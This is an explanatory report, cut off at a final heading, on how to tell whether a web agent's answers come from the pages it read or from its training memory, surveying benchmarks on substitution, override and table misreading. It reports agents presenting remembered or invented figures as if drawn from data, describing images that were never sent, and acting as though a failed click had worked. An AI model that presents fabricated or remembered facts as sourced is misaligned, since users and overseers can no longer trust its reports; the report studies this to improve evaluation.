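# Checking whether a web agent's facts come from the page it read or from its training data

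## What a web agent reads and where its facts can come from

A web agent is a language model that operates a browser. A person gives it a task in plain language, such as finding a train time or comparing two products, and the model clicks, types and scrolls through websites until it returns an answer. Much of this work is collecting facts from pages. But the model was also trained on a great deal of public text, perhaps including an older copy of the page it has just visited. A fact in its answer may therefore come from the page or from its training data, and the answer looks the same either way.

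### One turn of the loop

The browser fetches a page and renders it as a visitor would see it. A program around the model, called the harness, converts the page into an observation, which is a screenshot, text, or both. The model receives the observation with the task and a list of permitted actions, and replies with text that names one action. The harness carries out the action, the page changes, and the next turn begins. In *Read More, Think More*, Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026) describe the model as a policy, π(aₜ | I, oₜ, history), where the action at step t depends on the instructions I, the current observation oₜ, and the earlier observations and actions. The run ends when the model chooses an action that ends it, usually submitting an answer, or when it runs out of steps.

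In practice, the history is shorter than the formula suggests. *WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026), which presents a large training environment for web agents, reports that harnesses usually keep only about the last three screenshots because screenshots are bulky. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes an agent that came second in the WebRetriever Challenge, a contest on live websites. Its model receives the five most recent screenshots and the full text of its own earlier reasoning and actions, so what it wrote about a page remains in its input after the screenshot of that page has been dropped.

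Some agents also keep notes. A task such as comparing two prices needs the first price after its page has dropped out of view, so Bai and colleagues had their agent write down facts at every step. (They call this "memory"; this report says "notes" to avoid confusion with what the model has from training.) The sample notes in their prompt pair a label, such as a product's price, with a value, but do not record which screenshot showed it. The prompt also lets the model add entries but not change earlier ones, so a wrong price noted at step 4 is still there at step 12. Even so, after training the agent completed 34.5% of test tasks with notes and 31.5% without.

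So the final answer often repeats a note several steps after the page was on screen, when the model has nothing left to check the note against. Han gave the agent a stricter instruction, to submit only when the answer is visible on the current screenshot. This works for a single value but is awkward when parts of the answer are on different pages.

### What each kind of observation leaves out

A screenshot is a picture of the browser window. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark of tasks on desktops, phones and the web, gives the model only screenshots in its main setting, because they are available everywhere, while some applications don't expose a clean description of their contents. A screenshot preserves layout, so a price appears beside its label. It omits everything outside the window and some things a visitor would consider part of the window. Han reports values that appear only when the pointer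 hovers over a chart, and dropdown lists that never appear in the screenshot because the browser draws them outside the page. In one run the model clicked the same dropdown nine times and then gave up. A screenshot can also lose detail before the model sees it. The harness sent images of 1920×1080 pixels, and the service running the model shrank them to about 1440×810. Han noticed because every click landed at three quarters of its intended coordinates. The shrinking may also make small print harder to read, which would be less obvious.

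Page text means the HTML, the code that describes the page, or words extracted from it. It gives exact characters and includes content below the visible part of the page, but it can be very long. Enomoto and colleagues cite pages of 40,000 to 500,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text, on WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks. HTML also contains elements that the site's styling hides from visitors, so a model can find a value there that no screenshot would show. A screenshot can also show a value that the text lacks. Han found sites that protect their numbers with custom fonts. The underlying text holds rarely used characters, which only the site's own font draws as digits. On one site this affected only 3.5% of a line, but the affected part was the value the task asked for.

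An accessibility tree is the browser's structured list of a page's elements with their roles (heading, link, button) and labels. Browsers produce it for assistive software such as screen readers. The tree is compact; in an example from *Building Browser Agents* (2025), a form field takes more than a hundred lines of HTML but only a few lines of the tree. The paper warns that many live sites do not fully follow the accessibility guidelines, so the tree is only as good as the site's labelling. The model may also receive only part of the tree. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) prints two versions for the same shop-administration page. The longer one has the word "Scope:" before a button named "All Store Views", and the shorter one keeps the button but drops the word.

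The tree also obscures meaning that a visitor gets from the layout. Kwon and Lee point out in *Region4Web* (2026) that its nesting follows the markup and doesn't show explicitly which elements belong together. In their example from a shopping site, the tree lists the heading "Headphones", a link, an image, "$59", and then the heading for shoes. The model has to infer that the $59 goes with the headphones.

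No page format works best for every model. Enomoto and colleagues ran 330 WorkArena tasks with several models. GPT-5.1 used an average of 6,720 tokens per step with the accessibility tree and 56,653 with HTML, and its success rate rose from 55.8% with the tree to 73.3% with HTML. The success rate of the smaller open model gpt-oss-20b fell from 46.4% to 27.6%. Newer models have come out since, so the line between models that do better with HTML and models that do worse has probably moved. The experiment measured whether agents finished tasks, which is a looser test than whether they copied facts correctly. When tracing a fact, "the page" has to mean the observation the model received, because a price that is in the HTML but not on the screen is available to an agent that reads the HTML and not to one that sees only a screenshot.

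### Support and origin

Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from training alone, without reading a page. It is named after the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In the formula above, this knowledge is part of π rather than an input, so it is present at every step, whatever the observation contains.

Web agents do draw on their training data. An early version of Han's agent met a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep automated visitors out, and answered from memory. In another task the model invented an entire run in one reply, including the website's responses, and submitted an answer at step 1. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) let a search agent decide whether to search. Of its substantive answers, 17% came from training knowledge with no page cited. The share was 32% on the HotpotQA question set, which the model could largely answer unaided, and 3% on a set that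 included the finances of very small companies, which it could not. The 17% is probably an underestimate, because an answer that cites a page may still contain remembered facts that the page confirms. *AX is the New AEO* (2026), a study of agents visiting business websites, attributes 7–10% of the text of finished answers to training knowledge.

Because of that possibility, we need to separate support (whether the page shows the claim to be true) from origin (where the agent got the claim).

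A hypothetical museum charged adults $25 when a web agent's model was trained, but its page now lists $30 for adults and $22 for seniors. A user asks the agent for the adult price. If it reports $30, it has presumably read the right line. If it reports $25, it has used a remembered price that the page contradicts. If it reports $22, it has mistaken the senior price for the adult price. If the museum had never raised its adult price and the page still listed $25, the agent would report $25 whether it read the page or ignored it.

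| Origin of the reported adult price | The page supports it | The page does not support it |
|---|---|---|
| The page | $30, read from the adult line | $22, taken from the senior line |
| Training | $25, if the price never changed | $25, when the page lists $30 |
| A guess | $30, by luck | $28, for instance |

Comparing the answer with a screenshot separates supported claims from unsupported ones, as long as the comparison covers the whole claim. Searching only for the number 22 would miss the misreading, because 22 is on the page. Checking the full claim, "an adult ticket costs $22", would catch it. When an answer is unsupported, the screenshot also hints at its origin. $22 appears next to the word "seniors", which suggests a misreading, while $25 appears nowhere, which suggests memory. The hint isn't conclusive, because the museum might have charged adults $22 some years ago and the model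 might have remembered that price. When an answer is supported, the screenshot can't show its origin, because a correct price looks the same whether the model read it or remembered it.

A mismatch between an agent's answer and the page it read may not reveal where the answer came from. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that opened the abstract of a paper on image captioning. The abstract reports a gain of 2.8% on CIDEr, a score for caption quality. The agent answered 6.2%. The screenshot shows that the page does not support this answer, but the 6.2% could have come from training data, some other text or no particular source.

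Automatic checks of web agents mostly test whether the pages an agent saw support its answer, even when the checks' names suggest they test more. The *WebGym* checker looks for evidence in the screenshots for each fact the task requires, and then, under the heading "anti-hallucination", for every claim in the agent's answer. An agent that remembered $25 and then scrolled past a page listing $25 passes both checks. Han's rule is about origin, and requires the answer to come from the authoritative page, reached during the session, and not from parametric knowledge. A recording of the run can show that an agent broke this rule, because a fact cannot have come from a page that never loaded, as in the CAPTCHA case. But confirming that the agent followed the rule requires more than a recording. It takes a test that changes or removes the page to see whether the answer changes.

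Where an agent gets a price matters even when the price is right, because the agent may keep relying on memory after the price changes. An agent that reports a remembered $25 while the page lists $25 may well report $25 next month, when the page lists $30, and today's answer gives no warning of this. Experiments are needed to determine which value an agent reports when memory and page disagree. Live pages change. In 13 of the 100 public tasks that Han used for development, the benchmark's reference answer no longer matched the site, either because the data had changed or because the two used different definitions, such as global warming potential over 100 years and over 20. An outdated reference answer can even give a point to an agent that remembers the old value and deny it to one that reads the live page. A test of stable, well-known facts has a milder version of the same fault, since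 an agent could do well on it while hardly reading anything.

### What the page says and what is true

Knowing that a page supports a claim, or that the agent took the claim from that page, doesn't establish that the claim is true. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) notes that fetched documents can be stale, incomplete or deliberately misleading. An agent that copies such a document faithfully will repeat its errors. Catching those errors requires consulting other sources, which is a separate task from checking what the page says and whether the agent took its answer from it.

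A claim can also be true without being supported by the page. Rosset and colleagues quote a human annotator who had given an agent credit for listing the services at a UPS pick-up point, which sounded like normal UPS services. When the annotator rechecked the screenshots, none of the services appeared there. The pick-up point may well have offered every one, but the claims were still unsupported. A supported claim can also be wrong. If the museum's ticket desk now charges $32 and nobody has updated the website, an agent that reports $30 from the adult price line has read the page correctly, but the price is out of date.

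## How remembered facts replace or override page content

Suppose the museum's page lists $30 for adults and the agent reports $25, a price from its training data. In substitution, the model never receives the needed content and supplies a remembered or invented value instead. This can happen because a login wall blocks the page, the page fails to load, or the price is further down than the agent scrolls. In override, the $30 is in an observation, but the agent reports $25 anyway.

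An agent that substitutes a remembered fact for page content it never received needs either the page or the option to return no answer. Loading the page again may not help if the agent received the content and overrode it from memory. To tell these failures apart, we have to check whether the correct value was in any observation the model received before it answered.

### Pages that never arrive

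Blocked and broken pages are common enough to matter. Sixteen of the 100 public tasks Han used for development led to sites that Han's network could not reach. *WAREX* (2025), which adds faults to existing web-agent benchmarks, reproduces some milder problems that would lead a person to refresh the page: network errors with ten-second delays, server errors, and pages that load with a broken layout and dead buttons. The broken layout is probably the riskiest for fact collection, because some of the content loads and the agent may not notice that the rest is missing.

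*AgentHeal* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured what agents do when retrying doesn't unblock a page. Its 855 tasks cover nine families of barrier, such as dead links, login walls and rate limits. In the simulated part of the benchmark, each request comes in three versions: one with no barrier, one with a barrier and a legitimate alternative elsewhere, and one with a barrier and only look-alike pages. Average task success was 89.4% without barriers and 43.7% with them.

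The 43.7% figure does not measure substitution, because agents also failed by accepting look-alikes, breaking access rules, and retrying until they had used up their budget. But the benchmark could help measure substitution. Each candidate source has its own answer value, so an answer can be matched to the page it came from. If three pages about a museum listed $30, $31 and $33, an answer of $31 could be traced to one of them, while an answer of $25 would have to come from memory or invention.

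When an agent can reach neither a copy of the requested resource nor another version of it, *AgentHeal* passes the response only if it gives no answer and correctly names the barrier. Many scorers are less strict. A scorer that only compares the final answer with a reference value gives an honest blank the same score as a wrong answer, and gives full marks to a remembered value that happens to be right. Training against such a scorer gives the agent an incentive to answer from memory when it can't reach the source.

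An agent's instructions can also lead it to replace page content with remembered facts. *InfoSeeker* (2026) is a system in which a managing model directs several browsing agents. Its prompt for handling page errors tells the manager to retry, to try other sources or cached versions, and not to "reference the utilisation of training data or memory as a fallback". This is presumably meant to keep remembered facts out, but read literally it only forbids mentioning memory, so a model could obey it by using a remembered value without saying so. The prompt also forbids the manager to say that it was unable to complete the task, though that would be the most useful thing to report when a page never loaded.

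Missing data is hardest to notice when no error message appears. *SilentProbe* (2026) studied agents that query APIs, which return data directly to programs instead of through a web page. When an agent filtered by a category name that the service didn't recognize, it got zero rows and no warning. In one set of traces, the agents tried "information security", "security" and "cybersecurity", but the accepted term was "it". Of 192 runs, 94 ended on an empty response. The agents retried with a different value in 11 of those 94 runs, and none of the 11 recovered a result.

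In 41% of cases, the agent treated the empty response as a finding and gave the user a false negative. In 12%, it gave a fabricated figure. In eight of these runs, the same model answered from parametric knowledge that 5 to 7 million engineers work at US companies, without indicating that the number hadn't come from the data source. Fabricated figures were less common than false negatives, but they were the hardest error for a user to spot. A website's search filter can also return an empty list, but the 12% rate for APIs may not apply to web pages.

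Incomplete browsing produces no error either. Rosset and colleagues give the example of an agent asked for the highest-ranked team in the Western Conference of the NHL, the North American ice hockey league. The agent checked the Central Division but never opened the Pacific Division, the conference's other division. Every page it opened loaded normally. Its answer could accurately reflect what it read about the Central Division while relying on assumption or memory for the Pacific Division.

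### Questions about images that were never sent

Several experiments test the simplest form of substitution by asking a model about a picture without including the picture. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of such questions called Phantom-0. According to the news site The Decoder, it has 200 questions in 20 categories, covering medicine, science, technical subjects and everyday pictures. The researchers counted a "mirage" whenever the model described visual details without expressing doubt or mentioning that the image was missing.

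Given only the question, the models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added instructions common in image benchmarks, most models did so 90–100% of the time. Newer versions of a model sometimes had higher rates than older ones, so we can't assume the problem fades as models improve.

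The invented details included specific facts that a person might send an agent to collect, such as car license plates and expiration dates. Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose a nonexistent brain scan, chest X-ray, heart trace, tissue slide and skin photograph, 200 times each. Its answers leaned heavily toward disease, including heart attacks and melanoma, although "normal" was also a common answer.

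*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) hypothesizes that when an image is missing, the model fills in one that its training data make likely for the question. During training, every question about an image comes with a matching image, so the model has no examples of what to do without one. People tend to publish images that show something noteworthy, so the filled-in image is noteworthy too, which would account for the diseased scans. The hypothesis also suggests that a web agent would fill in a missing page with what such pages typically contained in its training data.

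The same paper argues that a model can do well in training while ignoring images, because it can often infer the answer from the question alone. For 46% of questions across the paper's ten subject areas, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image. Adding the image raised accuracy by between about 1 and 77 percentage points, depending on the area. Asadi and colleagues found a similar pattern in four models on six established benchmarks, where a model's accuracy without images was on average 70–80% of its accuracy with them. Guessing among the listed options explains part of that. But GPT-5.1 was less accurate when told there was no image and asked to guess than when it answered as if the image were there.

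These rates are probably too high for most web agents, because an agent usually still receives a screenshot when a page fails, with an error message or a blank area on it. Phantom-0 gives the model no image, which is closer to what happens when a harness fails to attach the screenshot.

In *KOALA*, Carragher, Rao and colleagues (2025) used image-editing models to remove the object that a question asks about from a picture, then put the question to vision-language models. In one example, they removed a bat from a child's hand and asked what the child was holding. None of the unmodified models acknowledged the problem in more than 30% of cases. The models, which included LLaVA-1.5 and GPT-4o-mini, were small or are now old. GPT-4o was especially prone to inventing an answer when the rest of the picture strongly suggested one. A web agent may well make the same mistake on a ticket page that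 shows the headings "Adults" and "Seniors" but whose prices failed to load.

### What substitution leaves in the record

The clearest sign that a remembered fact has replaced page content is a value that appears in none of the screenshots or page texts the agent received. Substitution is also more likely when the agent hit an error page or login wall shortly before answering, or answered right after a failed load without loading another page. In Han's example of an invented run, the agent submits a price at step 1, which is about as clear a sign as possible.

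The order of steps matters too. Suppose the agent writes "adult ticket: $25" in its notes at step 4, and the ticket page, which lists $25, first appears at step 9. A checker that searches all screenshots together would find support for the claim, but the agent can't have taken the value from that page because it wrote the note first.

The model's own account of what it saw is weak evidence. Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between the visual descriptions models wrote with an image and without one. An agent may therefore write "the page lists adult admission at $25" in its reasoning whether or not it received the page. The trajectory seldom shows whether a substituted value was remembered or invented, but comparing the value with the model's closed-book answer (its answer with no page and no tools) can help distinguish the two.

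### Freezing an agent before a risky step

Substitution is hard to study in full runs because a site may fail one day and load the next, and the agent may take a different path each time. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) avoids these problems by freezing the agent just before the moment when it is likely to go wrong.

They first looked through failures on existing benchmarks for situations that repeatedly led agents to act on things that weren't so. They settled on six:

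- A question falls outside what the agent knows from its task.
- The page does not change as expected after an action.
- The goal is impossible in that environment.
- The instructions are ambiguous or misleading.
- The earlier steps contain repetition or errors.
- A pop-up interferes.

Each test case is a saved copy of everything the model would receive at one point in a task: the task instructions, the history of actions and results, and the current observation. The model being tested receives this context and gives its next action. A second model, with instructions written for that type of situation, judges whether the action is faithful to the context.

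In one case, the agent has to message two colleagues about invalid passwords. After writing to Mike Chen, it tries to open the conversation with Mark Johnson, but the click fails and the screen still shows the conversation with Mike. A faithful agent would repeat the navigation, but this one continues as though the click had worked and sends Mark's information to Mike. In another case, the agent asks a colleague to approve deleting some code repositories, and the colleague replies with a question that nothing in the context answers. The agent writes "1–2 weeks". This second case is a simple example of substitution, in which the model produces a requested fact that is missing from its context.

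Zhang and colleagues sort unfaithful actions into three kinds, by whether they conflict with the task instructions, the history of the run, or the current observation. They separate these from ordinary mistakes, in which the agent acts on what is there but, for example, clicks the wrong button because it doesn't know the software.

The method would transfer easily to fact collection. A researcher could save a run at the point where the ticket page returns an error, then ask twenty models for the next action and count how many retry, look elsewhere, report the failure or state a price. Every model would face the same context, which live sites can't guarantee. However, a single action doesn't show whether the agent would have corrected itself a step later. Zhang and colleagues also chose their situations because agents tend to fail in them, so the benchmark's failure rates don't measure how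 often agents fail in everyday use. They report that even the strongest models they tested, all from 2025 or earlier, acted unfaithfully, and that the gap between open and proprietary models was smaller than expected.

### When the page is in view

Testing for override requires a different kind of experiment, which researchers call a knowledge conflict. They ask a model a question without giving it any evidence, then show it evidence for a different answer and check which answer it gives.

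Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, tested models on pictures that defy common sense, such as a wolf howling at the sun. For that picture, the models had to complete the sentence "The wolf is howling at the". Without the picture, LLaVA-NeXT-7B gave "moon" a probability of 78% and Gemma3-12B gave it practically 100%. With the picture, "sun" became more likely than "moon" in both models, and the probability of "moon" dropped to 17% in LLaVA-NeXT and 0.02% in Gemma3. Over more than 430 such pictures per model, the word matching the picture was usually more likely, but the remembered word stayed ahead in 27% of cases for LLaVA-NeXT and 24% for Gemma3.

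Ortu and colleagues then examined the models' attention heads, components that pass information from one part of the input to another, to find where the two answers compete. A small number of heads, mostly in the final layers, strongly favored either the picture's word or the remembered word. The 20 heads that most favored the picture directed about 60% of their attention to it, against an average of 22% across the model. By strengthening or weakening these heads, the researchers could shift the output toward the picture or toward memory. This suggests that a model that answers from memory may still have carried the value it was shown through most of its layers before the remembered value replaced it. The evidence is limited, however, because it comes from two fairly small models completing single words.

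In a related test, *KOALA* changed the color or shape of an object in a picture and asked models about it. The models gave the answer that fitted the original picture about 20% of the time. Faulty editing accounts for some of these answers. When two raters checked a sample, the new answer matched the edited picture in only 76% of cases, and where an edit had failed, the apparently remembered answer may have been correct.

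Memory looks fairly weak in both experiments, but Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, found more trouble with written passages. They first found the answer a model gave consistently across several phrasings of a question. They then showed the model a passage that agreed with that answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. One absurd passage attributes the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a dance party. They used several tasks that make different demands on the model's knowledge.

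When the task was to copy a sentence from the passage, it made little difference whether the passage contradicted what the model remembered. When the task was to answer a question using only the passage, every model did worse if there was a contradiction. The gap was largest for GPT-5.2, the newest and presumably most capable model in the test. Its accuracy was about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with passages that agreed with what it remembered.

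GPT-5.2 also made the reverse error, using the passage when told to ignore it and answer from its own knowledge. Under that instruction, it scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with its knowledge, 71.8% when the passage was absurd, and 33.7% when the passage was plausible but contradicted its knowledge. The model could not reliably follow an instruction to use only the passage or only its own knowledge. Its tendency to follow a plausible passage is useful for collecting facts from pages, but harmful when the passage comes from the wrong page.

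Sun and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Kortukov and others, which found that a model was more likely to stick to its remembered answer if that answer appeared anywhere in the text, even as a distraction. Web pages, including shopping and ticket pages, contain many such distractions. For example, a sale page may show the crossed-out old price beside the new one, and the old price is more likely to be in the training data.

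### The same evidence as text and as an image

The format in which an agent receives a page may also affect how often remembered facts override the page's content. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (Lee, Yoon and Kim, 2026) tested this by giving each of 13 models a passage that contradicted its remembered answer, once as text and once as a picture of the same text.

Their checks were strict. They asked each question five times without any passage and kept it only if the model gave the same answer every time. They then asked it three times with the passage, and counted the model as following the passage only if all three responses matched the passage's answer. From the rates for the two formats they calculated a normalized gap:

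gap = 100 × (image rate − text rate) / (image rate + text rate)

A positive gap means the model followed the picture more often than the text. The gap is not in percentage points and is easier to interpret as a ratio of the two rates. The table gives that ratio for some of the models on the two question sets, ConflictQA and NQ-Swap.

| Model | Image rate ÷ text rate, ConflictQA | Image rate ÷ text rate, NQ-Swap |
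|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| InternVL3-38B | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-vicuna-7B | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Since no rate can exceed 100%, Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio of 2.5 means that it consistently followed the typed passage on at most 40% of the ConflictQA questions. It didn't necessarily override the passage on all the others, because matching the passage in two responses out of three didn't count as following it. The format mattered much less for most of the other models. On ConflictQA, eight of the 13 models followed the two formats at rates within a tenth of each other. Lee and colleagues describe the preference for images as weak but pervasive, though it might be more accurate to call it clear in one or two proprietary models and slight elsewhere.

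They also gave models a text and an image that contradicted both each other and the models' memory. Reversing the order of the two switched the overall preference between text and image in 8 of the 13 models on ConflictQA and in 6 on NQ-Swap. InternVL3-8B strongly favored whichever came last. A screenshot and the page text sometimes differ, as on the sites with custom fonts. If an agent receives both, the value it reports might depend on the order in which the harness puts them.

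### Why the results differ, and what carries over to agents

Lee and colleagues criticize the wolf-and-sun experiment for not verifying what the models remembered. That is a little harsh, because Ortu and colleagues did test each sentence without the picture and dropped cases where the unusual word was already more likely. But checking the probability of one word is a looser test of memory than requiring five identical answers.

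I think the kind of conflict explains more of the difference. When a sentence describes a picture of a wolf howling at the sun, the picture is the best evidence of what that wolf is doing, and it doesn't contradict the general claim that wolves howl at the moon. But a passage that gives the wrong birthplace for a famous person makes a false claim about the world, so it is in one sense reasonable for a model to resist it.

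A museum's page about its own ticket price is closer to the wolf picture, because the page is the authority on that price and a new price is plausible. A remembered price may therefore override the page less often than the passage experiments suggest.

Another reason to expect lower rates is that the researchers selected facts that the models remembered firmly. Much of what people send agents to find, such as this week's opening hours at a small shop, is too obscure or recent for the model to remember. The risk is mostly with well-known facts that have changed.

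Other differences suggest that override could be more common in agents. In these experiments, the model gets a single picture or short passage along with the question. An agent may have to find one number in tens of thousands of tokens of HTML, and may write its answer several steps later, when the page is no longer in its input. Its task also tends to involve more than copying. To find the cheapest ticket for a family, for example, it has to select and combine prices. That is closer to the passage-based questions, where Sun and colleagues found interference, than to their copying task, where they found almost none. None of these knowledge-conflict experiments tested a web agent, so they show that override happens and what makes it more likely, but not how often it happens in agents.

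### Signs of override in a trajectory

In a clear case of override, a screenshot from before the answer legibly shows "Adults $30", the agent reports $25, and $25 appears nowhere in the run. If $25 does appear somewhere, perhaps as the student price, the agent may have misread the layout instead. The agent may also have made a copying error. In one of Rosset and colleagues' examples, the agent changed the name "Cardon" to "Caron", a dropped letter that can be explained without remembered facts.

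If an agent keeps notes, they help locate an error more precisely. For example, a page might show $30 when the agent answers $25. If the agent's note has $30, it recorded the page's value and lost it later. If the note already has $25 but the screenshot from that step shows $30, the agent made the error when extracting the value.

Some cases fall between override and substitution. The saved screenshot may be sharper than the version the model received, so a person can read a price that the model could not. Or the price may have been on screen at step 4, but the agent didn't note it, and the harness had removed the screenshot by step 12. This second case counts as override because the price appeared in an observation, but when the model answered, it had no more information about the price than if the page had never loaded.

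An agent can also receive an image and answer as if it had not. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that nobody can observe this from the output alone. The paper therefore compares each model's responses with and without the image, uses the comparison as an indirect label for this behavior, and tests whether the model's internal activity predicts that label.

### Counting the errors in real runs

Rosset and colleagues counted failures in complete runs by web agents. Their checker, the Universal Verifier, compares a run with its screenshots and classifies each failure it finds. The table shows the average number of failures per run classed as "hallucination" for GPT-5 and for Fara-7B, a small model built for operating computers. WebVoyager, Online-Mind2Web and WebTailBench are collections of web tasks.

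| Tasks | Fara-7B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| WebTailBench | 1.08 | 0.50 |

These are averages, and one run can contribute several hallucinations, so 0.82 doesn't mean that 82% of runs contained one. The counts also depend on the Universal Verifier's diagnoses.

The class has four main subclasses. Two concern actions, such as claiming to have submitted a form, and two concern facts. "Output fabrication" means that the agent stated a fact with no basis in the evidence, and most substitutions would belong here. "Output contradiction" means that the agent's claim conflicts with the evidence. Overrides belong in this subclass, but its definition explicitly includes misinterpreted pages, so an agent that mistakes the senior price for the adult price could be put in the same subclass as one that reports a remembered price.

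The counts therefore don't show how many errors came from memory. They may include many misreadings and false claims about actions, and may miss some remembered facts that the checker put in another category, such as wrong selection. They also leave out every remembered fact that the page happened to confirm.

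## How agents misread the structure of a page

An agent can copy a number from a page exactly and still report a wrong fact if it attaches the number to the wrong item. For example, it might give a museum's senior ticket price as the adult price.

Why an agent misreads a page depends partly on the format the model received. Converting a table to plain text keeps every character but loses the positions that connect a number to its labels. A screenshot preserves those positions, but shrinking it can blur the characters.

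### Rows, columns and merged headers

Suppose the museum moves its prices into a table, in which "Weekdays" covers the first two price columns and "Weekends" covers the last two.

| | Weekdays | | Weekends | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | Online | Desk | Online | Desk |
| Adults | $28 | $30 | $32 | $34 |
| Seniors | $20 | $22 | $24 | $26 |

A harness that flattens this table might give the model "Weekdays Weekends Online Desk Online Desk Adults $28 $30 $32 $34". The text has two day labels but four prices, and a model that pairs the second label with the second price will report $30 for a weekend. The HTML normally records that each day label spans two columns, but a harness that strips out attributes to shorten the page may remove that information. If the site builds its table out of generic boxes, the browser also has no rows or columns to list in the accessibility tree.

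In a screenshot, the headers stay above their columns, but the model has to follow a row across and a column down without slipping into a neighboring one. In a long table, the headers may have scrolled out of view by the time the right row appears.

*TableVista* (Yang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 models on 3,000 table questions, with each table rendered in ten ways, including as a web page, a spreadsheet and a simulated phone photo. GPT-5.4 averaged 72.1% when it had to answer without written reasoning. Fonts and colors hardly affected accuracy, but clutter did. GPT-5.4 scored 73.6% on the web-style tables, and blanking out some of the cells, while leaving enough to answer the question, raised that to 84.8%. Splitting the tables into separate blocks lowered it to 68.8%. An ordinary web page probably has more clutter than these tables, because menus, ads and recommended products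 add other numbers.

The researchers also sorted 100 errors by GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B. In 32% of them the model lined up the wrong cells, and in another 22% it misunderstood the table's structure. Only 4% came purely from misreading text. The 4% may be too low, because one example that the paper classes as an alignment failure began with a misread digit. GPT-5.4 had to compare a figure for men with one for women and report another value for the lower group. It found the right cells and its reasoning was sound, but it read 11.8 as 15.8, perhaps because of a nearby 15.2, so it chose men instead of women and returned 16.3 instead of 22.9.

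Agents can drop letters from names in much the same way. Rosset and colleagues describe an agent that had to find the best men's face wash according to GQ or Men's Health and buy it on Amazon. It wrote "Caron" where the screenshots had "Cardon", and their checker deducted a point. An agent that searches a shop for a misspelled name may find a different product and then report that product's price correctly.

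In *TableVista*, written reasoning removed most of the errors and raised GPT-5.4's average to 95.6%. Web agents usually reason before they act, so the scores without reasoning probably overstate their difficulty with clean tables. Models did worse on messier tables. *WildTableBench* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) has 928 questions about 402 screenshots, scans and photographs of tables from websites and forums. Huang, Sun and colleagues tested 21 models, with reasoning effort set high where the model allowed it. Gemini 3 Pro scored 67.9%, and no other model reached 50%.

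In one group of about 30 questions, the model must find the value at a given row and column or answer a question about the table's structure. An agent does much the same when it looks up a ticket price. Gemini 3 Pro answered only 46.7% of these questions correctly. For nearly all the models whose errors the researchers examined, most mistakes came from looking in the wrong place or misreading the right cell, rather than from faulty reasoning about the values.

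Huang and colleagues also asked models to retrieve 2,489 individual cells from 50 spreadsheet images. Accuracy was generally highest near the top left and fell toward the lower rows and right columns, although several models did slightly better again at the bottom edge. A model is therefore more likely to misread a price deep in a wide table than one near the top.

### Tables as text and as images

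In *Table Understanding and (Multimodal) LLMs* (2025), models' average scores were about 1–13% higher with tables as images than as text, depending on the metric. Scores across the four text formats differed by at most about 4%. This modest advantage for images applies to questions about single tables. How a whole page is encoded can make a much larger difference.

In *NEXT-EVAL*, Kim, Kim and Jeong (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to find the repeated records, such as the products in a list, on each of 164 saved web pages. The model had to identify each record's elements by their addresses, which describe where an element sits in the page's code. The researchers compared HTML stripped of most attributes with two versions in the data format JSON. The nested version keeps the page's hierarchy, and the flat version lists each address with its text, such as `/html/body/ul/li[2]/span` with "$999.00".

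They scored each record by its overlap with the correct one:

overlap = elements in both records / elements in either record

Suppose a product has a name, a price and a rating, and the model returns the right name and rating with the next product's price. The correct and returned records share two of four distinct elements, so their overlap is 0.5. The F1 score in the table, which has a maximum of 1, combines these overlaps and penalizes both missing and extra records.

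| Input | Average tokens per page | F1 score | Pages with an empty record in the model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTML without most attributes | 86,084 | 0.10 | 91% |
| Nested JSON | 34,107 | 0.40 | 60% |
| Flat JSON | 116,698 | 0.96 | 3% |

Flat JSON lists every address, so the model only has to copy the right ones. With HTML, it has to work out each address from the nesting, and it could match a price to the right product and still get the address wrong. Gemini's score of 0.10 on HTML therefore doesn't mean that it misread 90% of the values. The paper's "hallucination rate", in the last column, counts empty records rather than invented facts.

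Flat JSON also differs from flattened text because it keeps each item's location. Kim and colleagues left plain text out of the comparison because it has no locations to score. Their result suggests a model can group a page's elements well when each one comes with its location, but it doesn't show how much worse the model would do without locations.

### Labels that sit apart from the value

Many misreadings outside tables happen because a small or distant part of the page changes what a number means.

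| What the agent gets wrong | Screenshot | Page text | Accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the price of another size or color | A thin border may be the only sign of the selected option | The HTML may contain prices for every option | It shows which option is selected only if the site labels it |
| Takes a crossed-out price | The line may blur when the image shrinks | Plain text may give "$40 $30" with no line | It may omit the line |
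| Treats a sponsored item as an ordinary result | The word "Sponsored" may be small and pale | The word may be far from the price | The word may be a separate item |
| Misses a unit or footnote | The note may be below the visible window | A raised "1" after $30 may turn it into "$301" | The note may be many items away |

Shortening the HTML can make some of these errors more likely. For example, a site might mark a price as outdated only by naming its element "old-price" and using the stylesheet to cross it out. If the harness removes such names, the model gets two prices with no sign of which is current. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their stripped HTML may lose such cues.

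Some sites label things only by color, such as a booking calendar that shows sold-out days in gray. Plain text loses the color. A screenshot keeps it, but the model may not use it. On *WildTableBench*, Kimi K2.5 scored 66.7% on questions about what color something was or what the color stood for, 27.5% when it had to count items by color, and 35.5% when it had to combine color with another condition or a calculation.

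### Filters and sorted lists

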